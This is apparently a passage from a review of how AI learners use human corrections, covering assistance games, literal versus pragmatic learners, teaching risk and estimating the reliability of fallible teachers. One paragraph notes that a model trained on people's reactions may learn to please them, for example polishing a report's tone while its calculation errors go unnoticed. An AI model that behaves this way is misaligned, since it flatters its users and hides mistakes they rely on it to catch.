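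Suppose the coffee robot keeps the cup upright and avoids the laptop, and the teacher says "good job", which scores 10. The robot can conclude only that the two weights average about 10. If the teacher then praises it specifically for avoiding the laptop, and that praise scores 16, the robot can estimate a weight of 16 for avoiding the laptop and 4 for keeping the cup upright.

To find out how people talk when they teach, Sumers and colleagues had 104 pairs play a game. One player steered a robot that collected coloured shapes, and the other, who could see what each shape was worth, sent messages after each of ten rounds. Praise or criticism appeared in 63% of rounds and descriptions in 34%. Better-action advice, which says what the learner should have done and on which the barley method relies most, was the rarest kind, at 6%. This may be particular to the game, where it was easier to say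 which shapes were valuable than to spell out the best route. Teachers tended to start with descriptions, then switch to praise and criticism as the learner improved.

Another 148 people then taught artificial learners. The best earned 42.8% of the highest possible score, nearly as much as the human learners (44.3%), who had the advantage of seeing their score after each round. A learner that took remarks literally earned 34.7%, and a neural network trained on the earlier conversations did about as well.

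The most successful learner made two extra assumptions. When a teacher mentioned something without evaluating it, as in "pink circles", the learner treated the mention as approval. It also lowered its estimate of everything the teacher had not mentioned. The second assumption suits a game with a few shapes and colours, but it could mislead the barley farmer, whose neighbour names new factors one at a time.

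### Is the advice about this case or about every case?

The wording of a remark gives the learner a clue to how widely it applies. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, compare instructions, which name an action, with descriptions, which give the value of a feature. Their example is a guide who advises a tourist picking mushrooms. If the tourist will visit H patches, the value of a remark is

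(1/H) · (reward in this patch) + (1 − 1/H) · (average reward in future patches)

Suppose there are nine kinds of mushroom, since each is green, red or blue and either spotted, striped or plain. Green is worth 2, red 0 and blue -2. Spots add 1 and stripes subtract 1. Each patch has three different kinds, and this one has a spotted red, a striped red and a plain blue mushroom. A guide can tell a tourist "take the spotted red one" or "green is worth 2". If the remark doesn't help, the tourist picks at random.

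| Patches the tourist will visit | Value of the instruction | Value of the description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.67 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

The instruction is ideal in this patch but applies to only a third of future patches, because the others have no spotted red mushroom. Although the description is useless in this patch, it helps in most other patches. The advantage of describing what matters over giving instructions therefore grows with how much the learner will do unsupervised.

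A learner can also use the form of the advice to infer which cases the teacher had in mind. An instruction suggests that the teacher was thinking mainly about the present case, so the learner should generalise it cautiously, while a description suggests that the teacher had later cases in mind.

Sumers and colleagues tested this with 99 people, who each advised 28 imaginary tourists. Nearly all of them gave both instructions and descriptions. They preferred instructions for tourists who would visit one patch and descriptions for the rest. A learner that took their remarks literally would earn an average of 0.79 in future patches, where the maximum is 1.75. Two learners that assumed a fixed number of patches would earn 0.83 and 0.91. A learner that inferred the number from the remark would earn 0.94, slightly more than one that knew the true number (0.93), probably because people didn't follow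 the formula exactly.

The advice also reduced the losses from trial and error. Over 25 choices, a learner without advice fell short of the best choices by a total of 12.14, while the learner that inferred the number of patches fell short by 9.55.

The experiment shows that people adjust their wording to how widely they want their advice to apply. It does not show how well a learner could detect this in free conversation, because the participants chose their remarks from menus and the learner already knew what every word meant.

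### What language models change

The learners described so far either learned words from scratch or matched them against lists of synonyms. A large language model has learned from text how people use words like "gently" and "fungus", so it needs much less help with what they mean. It still has to work out what a correction refers to and how widely it applies. The three main ways to use a correction with such a model differ in how they handle generalisation.

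The model can turn the correction into part of a reward function. If the teacher says "don't carry coffee over my laptop", the model can write a line of code that subtracts reward whenever the cup is above the laptop. This adds a feature that nobody had listed, which the robot arms in the previous section couldn't do. But the teacher didn't say how large the penalty should be, or whether it should also apply to phones and empty cups, so the model has to guess. The teacher or a programmer can read the code to see what the model guessed.

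Another option is to store the correction and retrieve it when a similar request comes up, so that the model receives both together. The model's weights don't change, so the teacher can delete a correction that turns out to be wrong. How far the advice generalises depends on which requests are treated as similar. If the search is too strict, it retrieves advice about wiping up almonds gently only for almonds, and the robot scatters the walnuts. A search that is too loose also retrieves that advice for marker, which the robot then wipes too gently to remove from the table.

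A robot shouldn't save every remark as a rule. *Incremental Learning of Humanoid Robot Behavior from Natural Interaction* (2023) includes a conversation in which a user asks a robot controlled by GPT-4 to put some blocks in a green bowl. The robot drops them, although its software reports success. The user says "you dropped them, try again", and the robot repeats all four placements. The user then says that the gray block is still missing, and the robot fetches it. The robot had understood the request, and the user was only telling it what had happened. A system that saved "try again" as a rule for putting blocks in bowls would repeat placements that had already succeeded.

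The third option is to train the model on corrections, so that it behaves as if it had heard them in advance. One technique is to show the correction to a copy of the model, then train the original to respond as the copy would, without showing the original the correction. Suppose a user asks for a price and then says "in euros, please". The copy would have given the price in euros immediately, so the original learns to do so too. This saves the user from repeating the request, but because the same weights are used for everyone, the model might also start quoting prices in euros to people in Japan.

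A teacher can often notice more easily when a learner applies advice too narrowly than too widely, because the same mistake comes back and the teacher has to repeat the advice. Applying advice too widely can cause mistakes where the teacher isn't looking. The learner could ask whether the advice applies always or just this time, but each question takes the teacher's time.

### Learning only from the failures that someone corrected

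Corrections mostly follow failures, and a learner's failures change as it improves. *ADVISD* (Agrawal, Cui and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can limit a learner that trains on every correction. The learner is a small language model that advises a larger one, whose weights stay fixed, on tasks involving software tools. After an imperfect attempt, an automated reviewer reads the record of it and proposes corrections to the advice.

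In one of their examples, the larger model searches for flights reliably on its own but sometimes guesses the passenger's identification number, so the booking fails. The reviewer may suggest advising it to look the number up, and may also suggest more detailed advice about searching for flights. Both suggestions are sensible, but only the first would have prevented the failure.

Agrawal and colleagues analyse a simple case with two possible pieces of advice, one better than the other. In some situations the better advice prevents failures, and in others the larger model behaves the same way whatever it hears. Suppose corrections in the former situations favour the better advice by 0.8 to 0.2, and corrections in the latter favour neither. If the learner trains only on corrections, the probability p that it gives the better advice settles where

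log[p/(1 − p)] = (1 − ω) · log(0.8/0.2)

and ω is the share of corrections that come from failures the advice couldn't have prevented. With ω = 0.2, the learner gives the better advice 75% of the time. With ω = 0.5 this falls to 67%, and with ω = 0.8 to 57%. As the learner improves, it prevents more of the preventable failures, so the remaining corrections come increasingly from the others and ω rises. Its own progress makes its training data less useful.

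Discarding corrections at random doesn't help in this model, because ω stays the same. The learner needs to discard a larger share of the corrections that have no effect than of those that do. To find the ones with no effect, Agrawal and colleagues have the learner estimate the probability of the larger model's actual response with and without the advice. They keep a correction if the gap between the two estimates is larger than 95% of the gaps that irrelevant advice from other tasks produced. They also keep corrections for moments when the learner should have spoken but stayed silent.

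They tested this on two sets of tasks, BFCL-v3 and EnvScaler, with Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the larger models. All the learners in the table also trained on a reward for completing tasks, and each score is an average over three training runs:

| Corrections used | BFCL-v3, Gemini | BFCL-v3, Claude | EnvScaler, Gemini | EnvScaler, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 58.9 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
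| All | 62.7 | 59.7 | 81.1 | 81.4 |
| A random selection | 62.9 | 60.6 | 80.9 | 81.1 |
| Those where the advice seemed to matter least | 61.1 | 58.3 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| Those where it seemed to matter most | 67.8 | 63.1 | 84.8 | 84.6 |

Using every correction raised the score by about one point, while choosing carefully which ones to use raised it by four to six. Without further training, the BFCL-v3 learners also improved the larger models' results on four other benchmarks, by an average of 2.7 points for Gemini and 3.6 for Claude. What they had learned therefore applied beyond the tasks on which they were corrected.

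The automated reviewer could read the whole record and the results of the task's own checks. But people correct only the failures they notice and think worth mentioning, and a model trained on their reactions may also learn to please them. For example, a user who reads only the summary of a financial report may correct its tone many times without finding the mistake in the report's calculations.

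## What does a learner gain by assuming a cooperative teacher?

Suppose the farmer asks whether to spray this year, and the neighbour replies, "It's been a hot spring." Taken literally, the reply only describes the weather. By assuming that the neighbour is trying to help, the farmer can also conclude that temperature affects whether to spray, and that the answer is probably yes.

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, explained how listeners draw such conclusions. He argued that people expect each other's remarks to serve the purpose of the conversation, and he divided this expectation into four groups of maxims:

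- Quantity: give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
- Quality: don't say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid ambiguity.

Davies (2000) gives the example of someone who asks whether there is another pint of milk and is told "I'm going to the supermarket in five minutes." The reply would be irrelevant unless the speaker believed that the milk had run out and meant to buy some. Nothing suggests that the speaker has stopped cooperating, and the speaker can expect the listener to infer this belief and intention. The listener therefore treats both as part of the message.

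The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* points out that the maxims can conflict. The barley teacher resolves one such conflict by choosing the phrase "in the last step", which is brief and true but ambiguous.

Sincerity, competence and relevance each allow the learner a different inference:

| Assumption | What the learner can infer | If the neighbour says "fungus spoiled your crop" |
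|---|---|---|
| Sincerity | The teacher believes what they say | The neighbour believes it was fungus |
| Competence | What the teacher believes is true | It was fungus |
| Relevance | What the teacher mentions matters for the learner's task | Fungus affects the reward and belongs in the farmer's model |

Sincerity and relevance correspond closely to Grice's maxims. Competence is a stronger requirement than Grice's demand for adequate evidence, because a speaker with adequate evidence can still be wrong. The inferences also build on one another. If the neighbour might be lying, for example, the farmer can't infer anything about the crop from their expertise.

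Together, these assumptions save the farmer a lot of time. Only four seasons in ten are hot, so testing fungicide in ten hot seasons would take about 25 years, and the farmer would have to know about fungicide first. But the assumptions would also make the farmer accept a mistaken, irrelevant or dishonest remark without checking it.

### A game with one shared reward

Grice described conversation, but a teacher can also cooperate through actions. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modelled this as a game between a person and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. Here the person is the teacher and the robot is the learner. Both receive the same reward,

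R(s, a, b; θ)

where s is the current situation, a is the teacher's action, b is the learner's action, and θ describes what the teacher wants. Both players see the situation and each other's actions. Both also know how probable each value of θ was at the start, but only the teacher knows the true value. The model assumes that θ is fixed, although real people may not have such settled goals.

The learner tries to maximise the teacher's reward without adopting the teacher's desires as its own. For example, a robot that sees someone reach for coffee every morning should learn to make coffee for that person rather than learn to want coffee.

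The teacher and learner share a reward, so the teacher benefits when the learner understands θ and may do something other than the task to help the learner understand it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that making a cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make coffee. Explaining the steps and showing the robot where the spare coffee is would be better.

Their smallest example has one move for each player. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ can be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. The teacher makes two items in any combination. The learner sees them, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ = 0.49, so that staples are worth very slightly more:

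| The teacher makes | Value of the teacher's items | The learner infers | The learner makes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | θ is below 0.5, and 0.25 on average | 90 staples, worth 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | θ is about 0.5 | 50 of each, worth 50 | 51.00 |

Two staples are worth 0.02 more to the teacher than the alternative, but making them would lead the learner to think that the teacher strongly prefers staples. By giving up that 0.02, the teacher gains 4.1 from what the learner does next.

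In general, making two staples leads to a total reward of 92 · (1 − θ), while making one of each leads to 51. The teacher should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. A teacher who ignored the learner would do so only if θ were exactly 0.5. The example shows that the best action for a teacher can differ from the best action for someone working alone. Averaged over all values of θ, however, teaching raises the total reward only slightly, from 69 to about 69.3.

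Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a clearer benefit in simulations where a teacher steers a robot around a grid before the robot moves on its own. A teacher who only maximised reward went straight to the best spot and stayed there. An instructive teacher also visited the other good area, and the robot inferred the rewards more accurately. The instructive demonstrations led to significantly better results over 500 randomly chosen reward functions.

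The instructive teacher did best when the learner assumed a moderate rationality coefficient λ. When λ is close to 0, the learner learns nothing from demonstrations. When λ is very large, the learner may expect the same path for many different goals, so the teacher cannot show which goal is right.

### Literal and informative teachers

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) distinguishes a literal teacher, who simply pursues the goal, from an informative teacher, who chooses examples to inform the learner. A literal learner assumes that its teacher is literal, while a pragmatic learner assumes that its teacher is informative.

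In one example, a robot watches somebody walk and has to infer whether people may walk on the grass. If they may, a literal teacher is equally likely to use the grass or the pavement, but an informative teacher always uses the grass to show that it is allowed. If they may not, both teachers use the pavement.

Suppose the learner thinks the grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, and then sees the teacher use the pavement. A literal learner assigns a probability of 2/3 to the grass being forbidden. A pragmatic learner is certain that it is forbidden, because an informative teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed.

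Now add some invented rewards. The learner can later take a shortcut over the grass, which gains 3 if this is allowed and loses 1 if it isn't. After seeing the teacher on the pavement, the literal learner still takes the shortcut, because it expects to gain 1/3 × 3 − 2/3 × 1 = 1/3. The pragmatic learner stays off the grass. Their average rewards are:

| | Literal learner | Pragmatic learner |
|---|---|---|
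| Informative teacher | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Literal teacher | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The worst result comes from a pragmatic learner with a literal teacher, who may use the pavement for no particular reason. Milli and Dragan proved that this holds for any game with a shared reward, apart from possible ties:

1. With an informative teacher, a pragmatic learner does at least as well as a literal one, because its assumption is correct.
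2. With a literal learner, an informative teacher does at least as well as a literal one, because informing that learner is what the teacher is trying to do.
3. With a literal teacher, a literal learner does at least as well as a pragmatic one, because its assumption is correct.

A pragmatic learner with a literal teacher therefore never does better than a literal learner with an informative teacher. But this compares results with two different teachers. In the grass example, the pragmatic learner does 0.25 worse than the literal learner when the teacher is literal, and 0.50 better when the teacher is informative. The pragmatic learner would therefore do better on average if more than a third of teachers were informative. The proof shows only that the literal learner is safer in the worst case.

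Milli and Dragan also used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through small grids with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or deducted two points. Some participants earned money only for their own points. Others were told that a learner would watch them, and also earned money for the learner's points.

As the proof predicts, a pragmatic learner did significantly worse with people who weren't trying to teach than a literal learner did with people who were. But the literal learner did slightly better than the pragmatic learner with people who were trying to teach, although this difference wasn't significant.

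One reason is that people varied. The informative model was the better description of only 70.0% of those trying to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture of teachers, the pragmatic learner's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed. But the pragmatic learner was still more accurate in that simulation, so people must also have differed from the model in other ways.

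Giving the pragmatic learner a more accurate model of people's behaviour did not help. A model can become more accurate by better predicting how often people take a path that makes sense for only one goal. But the learner would have inferred the goal from that path anyway, and the improvement doesn't help it interpret ambiguous paths.

### When the teacher and the learner see different things

An informative teacher also needs to know what the learner can recognise. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) gives an example with five cells in a row, with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, where the learner can recognise only the middle cell. The best policy is to go to the right-hand end and alternate between the last two cells, which gives an average reward of 0.75 per step.

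If the teacher demonstrates this, the learner sees only how often the teacher passes through the middle. Going to the left-hand end and alternating there looks the same, but earns −0.75 per step. The teacher would do better in the worst case by alternating between the middle cell and the one to its right. This earns only 0.25, but the policy the learner could confuse it with loses only 0.25.

Haug and colleagues measure this danger by what they call the teaching risk. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of features, with a weight vector w* of length one. The teaching risk is

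ρ = max w* · v

where v ranges over all changes in the features, of length at most one, that the learner can't detect. If the learner sees some features and not others, ρ is the length of the part of w* that belongs to the missing ones. For example, if yield has a weight of 0.6 and fungus has a weight of −0.8, a farmer who has never heard of fungus has a teaching risk of 0.8.

Their central result limits how far the learner's true reward can differ from the teacher's. The difference is less than

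ε/σ + ρ · D

Here ε is how closely the learner matches the teacher on the features it can see, σ measures how much the learner's view shrinks differences in those features, and D is the greatest distance between the feature totals of any two policies. More demonstrations can reduce ε, but they don't change ρ. If D = 10, the farmer could match the teacher's yields exactly and still fall short by as much as 8.

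The teacher can reduce the teaching risk ρ only by giving the learner new features. Haug and colleagues tested a teacher who always adds the feature that lowers this risk most. In simulated grids, learners improved faster with this teacher than when features were added at random. Learners often did well even when the risk was fairly high, so the bound is conservative. This teacher has to know the true reward and what the learner can see.

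Even a learner that understands a demonstration may be unable or unwilling to follow it. Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Learner-aware Teaching*, give the example of a vegetarian who watches somebody cook roast chicken. In their simulations, a learner collects stars worth 1.0, pluses worth 0.9 and dots worth 0.2, but avoids areas around green and yellow markers. The green markers are near the stars and the yellow ones are near the pluses. The table shows the average reward over ten random grids:

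| What the learner avoids | The teacher ignores this | The teacher allows for it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.99 | 8.00 |
| Cells within 1 step of green | 0.01 | 7.20 |
| Cells within 2 steps of green, and yellow cells | 0.01 | 4.86 |
| Cells within 2 steps of green or 1 of yellow | 0.01 | 3.15 |
| Cells within 2 steps of green or yellow | 0.00 | 1.30 |

A teacher who ignores the constraints demonstrates the best policy overall, which is to go to the nearest star and stay there. The learner won't go near the star, and it learns nothing from the demonstration about the pluses, which are almost as valuable. A teacher who knows the constraints demonstrates the best policy that satisfies them.

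Tschiatschek and colleagues also studied a teacher who doesn't know the learner's constraints but watches how the learner responds to each demonstration and adjusts the next one. They proved that one such method, used with a learner whose constraints are strict, ends within a chosen margin of the best result those constraints allow. In simulations, it came close to that result within a few rounds.

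### How far assistance games have been scaled

Solving an assistance game exactly is difficult because the learner has to plan for everything it might discover about θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the calculation by an exponential factor, but researchers still worked with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) raised the number to more than 10⁴⁰⁰. Its learner helps a person build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, but can't see the plan. Both players gain a point for each block that either correctly places or removes, and lose a point for each mistake.

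A standard reinforcement learning method, PPO, learned to do almost nothing. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it stopped placing them. The most successful variant built only 7% of the house.

AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. One part of its neural network predicts which block belongs in each position, and another predicts what the person will do next. The program uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of actions. When it helped a simulated person build a house, it built 27% of the house, reduced the person's building actions from 200 to 158, and raised the share of the house completed from 71% to 80%.

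Laidlaw and colleagues also tested the assistant with real people, who each built the same house several times. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human helper. They were particularly impressed by how it learned from corrections. When somebody removed one or two wrong blocks, it often removed the remaining wrong blocks itself.

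This is good evidence that a learner can handle an enormous number of goals when the goals share a structure. The houses were new to the assistant, but they came from the same collection as the ones it had trained on. Every possible goal was also an arrangement of ten known block types, so the assistant never faced the barley farmer's problem of discovering a new kind of factor.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a teacher and a learner who play repeatedly, where only the teacher sees the true state of the world. It gives each player a learning method that guarantees they eventually earn about 63% (1 − 1/e) of the best possible reward. Ignoring slowly growing factors, the total shortfall from that level over T rounds is at most of the order T^(3/4), so halving the bound on the average shortfall per round takes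 16 times as many rounds.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also proved that guaranteeing more than 63% in every such game is computationally intractable, though a particular game may be much easier.

### People who do not play the equilibrium

In the paperclip example, the teacher and the learner each respond as well as possible to the other, which game theorists call an equilibrium. A real person with θ = 0.49 might simply make two staples. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program both players to follow an agreed policy. Milli and Dragan's results suggest that a learner can do worse if it expects people to teach as the model predicts.

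One reply is to train the learner to respond to people as they actually behave. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and compared the recordings with several simulated builders. Simulated builders that only maximised reward finished around 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. A builder that combined imitation of the recordings with planning finished 26%, and they used it to train the assistant they tested with people. A learner trained this way needs a good model of how people behave, but people don't have to play an equilibrium.

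Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) instead defend the pragmatic learner in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, arguing that it gives people more control. In their example, a teacher and a learner have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. A wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

Suppose the learner initially gives the wide shape a probability of 0.2. The teacher wants the wide shape and puts a block at the side. A literal learner reasons that somebody building the tall shape would have done this half the time, so the probability of the wide shape rises only to

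0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3

The learner still thinks the tall shape is more likely and puts its block on top. If the teacher had started with a block on top, the learner would have put its own at the side, which also makes the tall shape, so the teacher can't get the wide shape whatever they do. The same happens whenever the learner initially gives the wide shape a probability below 1/3, however rational it assumes the teacher to be.

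A pragmatic learner expects a teacher who wants the tall shape to put a block on top, because that is just as good for the task as putting it at the side and avoids confusion. It therefore takes a block at the side to mean the wide shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that one round of this reasoning finds the best possible policies in any game where the reasoning gives every goal its own signal and sending the signals loses the teacher no reward. They also gave a quick way to check whether a game meets these conditions.

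The pragmatic learner still makes mistakes if the teacher is literal. If 80% of teachers want the tall shape and half of those put their block at the side, it builds the wrong shape for 40% of teachers. The literal learner always builds the tall shape, so it is wrong for only 20%. But a teacher who sees the pragmatic learner build the wrong shape can start with a block on top next time. A teacher who wants the wide shape can't get the literal learner to build it with any move. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their method only by calculation on the block example, so it is unknown how quickly people would learn to use such signals.

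## What happens when the teacher makes mistakes?

Innes and colleagues assume that the teacher is cooperative. They accept that this may not hold for people, and leave relaxing the assumption to future work. Their rules are still precise enough to work out what a false statement would do to the learner. The consequences below are deduced from those rules, not observed in an experiment.

### One false statement in the barley method

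Suppose the farmer knows about fungicide but can't observe any difference between seasons. After a hot season, the neighbour correctly says spraying would have been better. The next season is also hot and the farmer sprays, but the neighbour mistakes drought damage for harm done by the fungicide and says not spraying would have been better. The default interpretations of the two remarks contradict each other, as they would if a hidden variable had changed between the seasons. The farmer's rules allow only a hidden variable as the explanation, so it asks what was different before it acted.

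The method guarantees that this question has a true answer only if both corrections were right. If the two seasons were identical, the true answer is "nothing", which the formal language allows but the method has no step for handling. If the seasons did differ, the neighbour might truthfully reply that local concern about pesticides was higher in one of them. The farmer then adds local concern to its model and gives up its default interpretations of earlier advice, which removes the contradiction without anyone noticing the mistake.

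A mistaken correction can also leave the farmer with a permanent false belief. After any better-action advice, the farmer concludes that some outcome is worth more than the reward it just received. Suppose the best possible harvest is worth 40, the farmer gets it, and the neighbour wrongly says that another grain would have been better. The farmer so assigns 40.1 to some combination of yield and protein that it hasn't seen yet, and may start choosing actions to reach it.

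Once the farmer has seen every combination, no reward function fits its list of facts, so it asks the neighbour what else affects its reward. Each new yes-or-no variable doubles the number of combinations where the imaginary outcome might be found. When the neighbour has named everything that affects the reward, it has no true answer left to give, and the farmer is stuck because the method postpones any further update until it gets a new variable.

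Other false or irrelevant statements do less damage, but the farmer can't remove what they add:

| The neighbour says | What the farmer does | What later harvests can change |
|---|---|---|
| "You care about the colour of the straw" | Adds straw colour to the reward scope, which doubles the number of rewards to learn | It can learn that both colours earn the same, but the variable stays |
| "Rain affects local concern" | Gives a probability of zero to every diagram without that arrow | It can learn that the effect is negligible, but the arrow stays |
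| Something about the village fair | Adds the fair to its model and has to connect it to the reward | It can learn that the fair hardly matters, but the fair stays |

The arrow stays because the farmer updates probabilities by multiplying them, and zero times anything is still zero. If the neighbour also said that local concern affects rain, the two arrows would form a loop, and no diagram could satisfy both statements.

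Unnecessary variables mainly slow the farmer's learning. Each yes-or-no variable that points to yield doubles the rows in the probability table for yield, so each row is estimated from about half as many harvests. The farmer also replaces its old records with 20 imaginary harvests whenever it hears of a new variable. If the neighbour mentioned something irrelevant every 20 seasons, the farmer would never have more than about 40 harvests' worth of evidence.

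The rule that every variable must influence the reward can create false arrows even when the teacher is perfect. In one of Innes and colleagues' barley runs, the learner had too little data to detect precipitation's weak effect on nitrogen. Because the rule required precipitation to affect something, the learner drew a false arrow from precipitation to local concern.

### Corrections that come late or not at all

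People also make mistakes of timing. In their 2021 paper, Appelgren and Lascarides returned to their tower-building task with a teacher who sometimes misses a mistake or corrects an action that was fine, perhaps because they have just noticed an earlier one. A mistake is direct if the top two blocks break a rule, and indirect if the action leaves some other block with nowhere to go. This gives four types of teacher error:

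- missing a direct mistake
- giving a correction for a direct mistake when the last action was fine
- missing an indirect mistake
- giving a correction for an indirect mistake when the last action was fine

Late corrections can teach the learner wrong meanings for words as well as wrong rules. Suppose every red block must sit on a blue block, and the learner puts a red block on a green one. The teacher doesn't notice until the learner has added a yellow block on top, then says "no, put red blocks on blue blocks". A learner that assumes the correction is about its last action will conclude either that the yellow block is red or that the red block beneath it is blue. It then saves the mislabelled block as an example of that colour and uses it to interpret later corrections.

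Appelgren and Lascarides' learner distinguishes between whether the teacher gave a correction and whether one was due for the last action, which the earlier learner treated as the same. It observes the first but has to infer the second. Two probabilities connect them: how often the teacher says nothing when a correction is due, and how often the teacher gives a correction when none is due.

The same change means that silence no longer proves that the last action was correct. Suppose the learner thinks there is a 30% chance that it has just broken one, and the teacher says nothing. If the teacher never gives unnecessary corrections, the chance becomes:

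| Share of mistakes the teacher misses | Chance that the action broke a rule, after silence |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 10% | 4% |
| 50% | 18% |
| All | 30% |

A teacher's silence is still good evidence of approval if the teacher is fairly attentive, but it is no evidence if the teacher misses every mistake. A correction also doesn't prove that the last action broke a rule, because the teacher sometimes objects to correct actions. If the teacher misses 10% of mistakes and objects to 5% of correct actions, a correction raises a 30% chance that the last action broke a rule to 89%.

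Appelgren and Lascarides compared this learner with their earlier one, which trusted its teacher completely. When the earlier learner received contradictory evidence, it ignored everything the teacher had said about the current tower and moved on to the next. The researchers tested both learners on 50 sets of rules, with 50 towers per set, and used a program as the teacher.

In one set of tests, the teacher missed between 10% and 100% of indirect mistakes. Appelgren and Lascarides expected this to be the most common human error, because spotting an indirect mistake requires thinking through all the remaining moves. Both learners made significantly more mistakes than with a perfect teacher, but by the end they seemed to have learned the task equally well. Allowing for the teacher's errors made no difference, even when the teacher missed every indirect mistake. Appelgren and Lascarides explain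 that the learner could still trust every correction it received. The earlier learner must have misread some silences as approval, but this apparently did it little harm.

In the other tests, the teacher sometimes missed direct mistakes and sometimes gave unnecessary corrections for them, each with a probability of 10% or 25%. Both learners did much worse than with a perfect teacher, but the earlier one's performance dropped far more, especially at the higher error rate. In a significant number of cases, it failed to learn the task and acted almost at random. The learner that allowed for errors avoided most of these failures. The tests did not include unnecessary corrections for indirect mistakes.

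The researchers gave the new learner a large advantage by telling it the teacher's true error rates. The learner also needed more computation, because a fallible teacher's remarks leave most combinations of rules and colours possible, whereas a perfect teacher's remarks rule most of them out. Exact calculation became impractical, so the learner tracked only the most probable combinations.

### How much one correction is worth

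A learner that knows how reliable its teacher is can weigh each correction by Bayes' rule. Suppose the farmer thinks there is a 20% chance that spraying pays in seasons like the last one. If it does, spraying gains 15 a season on average, and if it doesn't, spraying loses 5. The neighbour says that spraying would have been better. If the neighbour is right 90% of the time, the probability that spraying pays becomes

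(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.69

| | Neighbour right 90% of the time | Neighbour right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that spraying pays, before the correction | 20% | 20% |
| Probability after the correction | 69% | 27% |
| Average gain from spraying, before | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Average gain from spraying, after | 8.8 | 0.5 |

The farmer would need six independent corrections from the less reliable neighbour to become as confident as after one from the more reliable neighbour.

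A learner that can't weigh advice this way may need a very reliable teacher. In *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2018) simulated a robot that wipes a table while another program advises it on about a quarter of its actions. They varied how often the advice was right and how often the learner followed it. When 75% of the advice was right, the learner did not do significantly better than one that learned alone, and at 80% the two still performed similarly. At 95%, it did about as well as with perfect advice.

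Errors matter a lot in this task because a single wrong action can end an attempt. Suppose an attempt takes 20 steps and the learner has a 25% chance of following advice at each one. If 20% of the advice is wrong, the chance that it causes at least one wrong step is 64%. If 5% is wrong, the chance is 22%.

More frequent advice did not make up for poor advice. When 75% of the advice was right, the learner's reward fell slightly as advice became more frequent. With less reliable teachers, a learner that followed only a quarter of the advice did much better than one that followed all of it. With a perfect teacher, following a quarter of the advice still earned far more than learning alone. But this learner ignored advice at random, so it was as likely to discard good advice as bad.

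Cruz and colleagues also found that a program that performs worse can be a better teacher. One program had learned a short way to clean the table and earned an average reward of 0.11 per attempt. Another had explored two different ways and averaged slightly less than zero. Learners taught by the second program earned more and learned faster, because it could give useful advice in situations that the first had rarely or never encountered. A single percentage for a teacher's reliability can therefore be misleading, since the teacher may be reliable in familiar situations and guess in others.

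### Estimating how reliable a teacher is

In practice, the learner doesn't know how often its teacher is right. An earlier method called Advise had to be given this rate. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes estimating the rate for each of several teachers as their feedback arrives, and asking for feedback where it should be most informative.

A teacher's reliability is easier to estimate when there are several teachers, because the learner can compare them. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) describes a method that alternates between two steps. It infers the most likely true preference from everyone's judgements, giving more weight to people it considers reliable, then re-estimates each person's reliability from how often they agreed with that preference. If the reliability estimates are right, one teacher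 who is right 90% of the time outweighs five opposing teachers who are each right 60% of the time.

In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Agarwal, Shejole and colleagues (2026) give each teacher a separate rationality coefficient λ and learn these coefficients together with the rewards. We can't separate λ from the scale of the reward using one teacher's choices alone, but if several teachers share the same reward, we can infer that those who choose more consistently have a higher λ.

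*RE-PO* (2025) used a similar approach to train language models on MultiPref, a set of judgements from 227 people. Even when the method started by assuming that people were 95% or 99% reliable on average, it gave some of them clearly lower reliability scores. These people's judgements consistently conflicted with the preferences the model was learning, so someone who disagreed with the majority for good reasons would also get a low score.

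A learner can check whether each person's answers are consistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests scoring people on whether they give the same answer at different times, with different wording and with the options in a different order, then giving less weight to those who don't. This can identify careless answers without treating disagreement with other people as an error. But it can't detect consistent mistakes, so a neighbour who always mistakes drought for fungus would get a perfect score.

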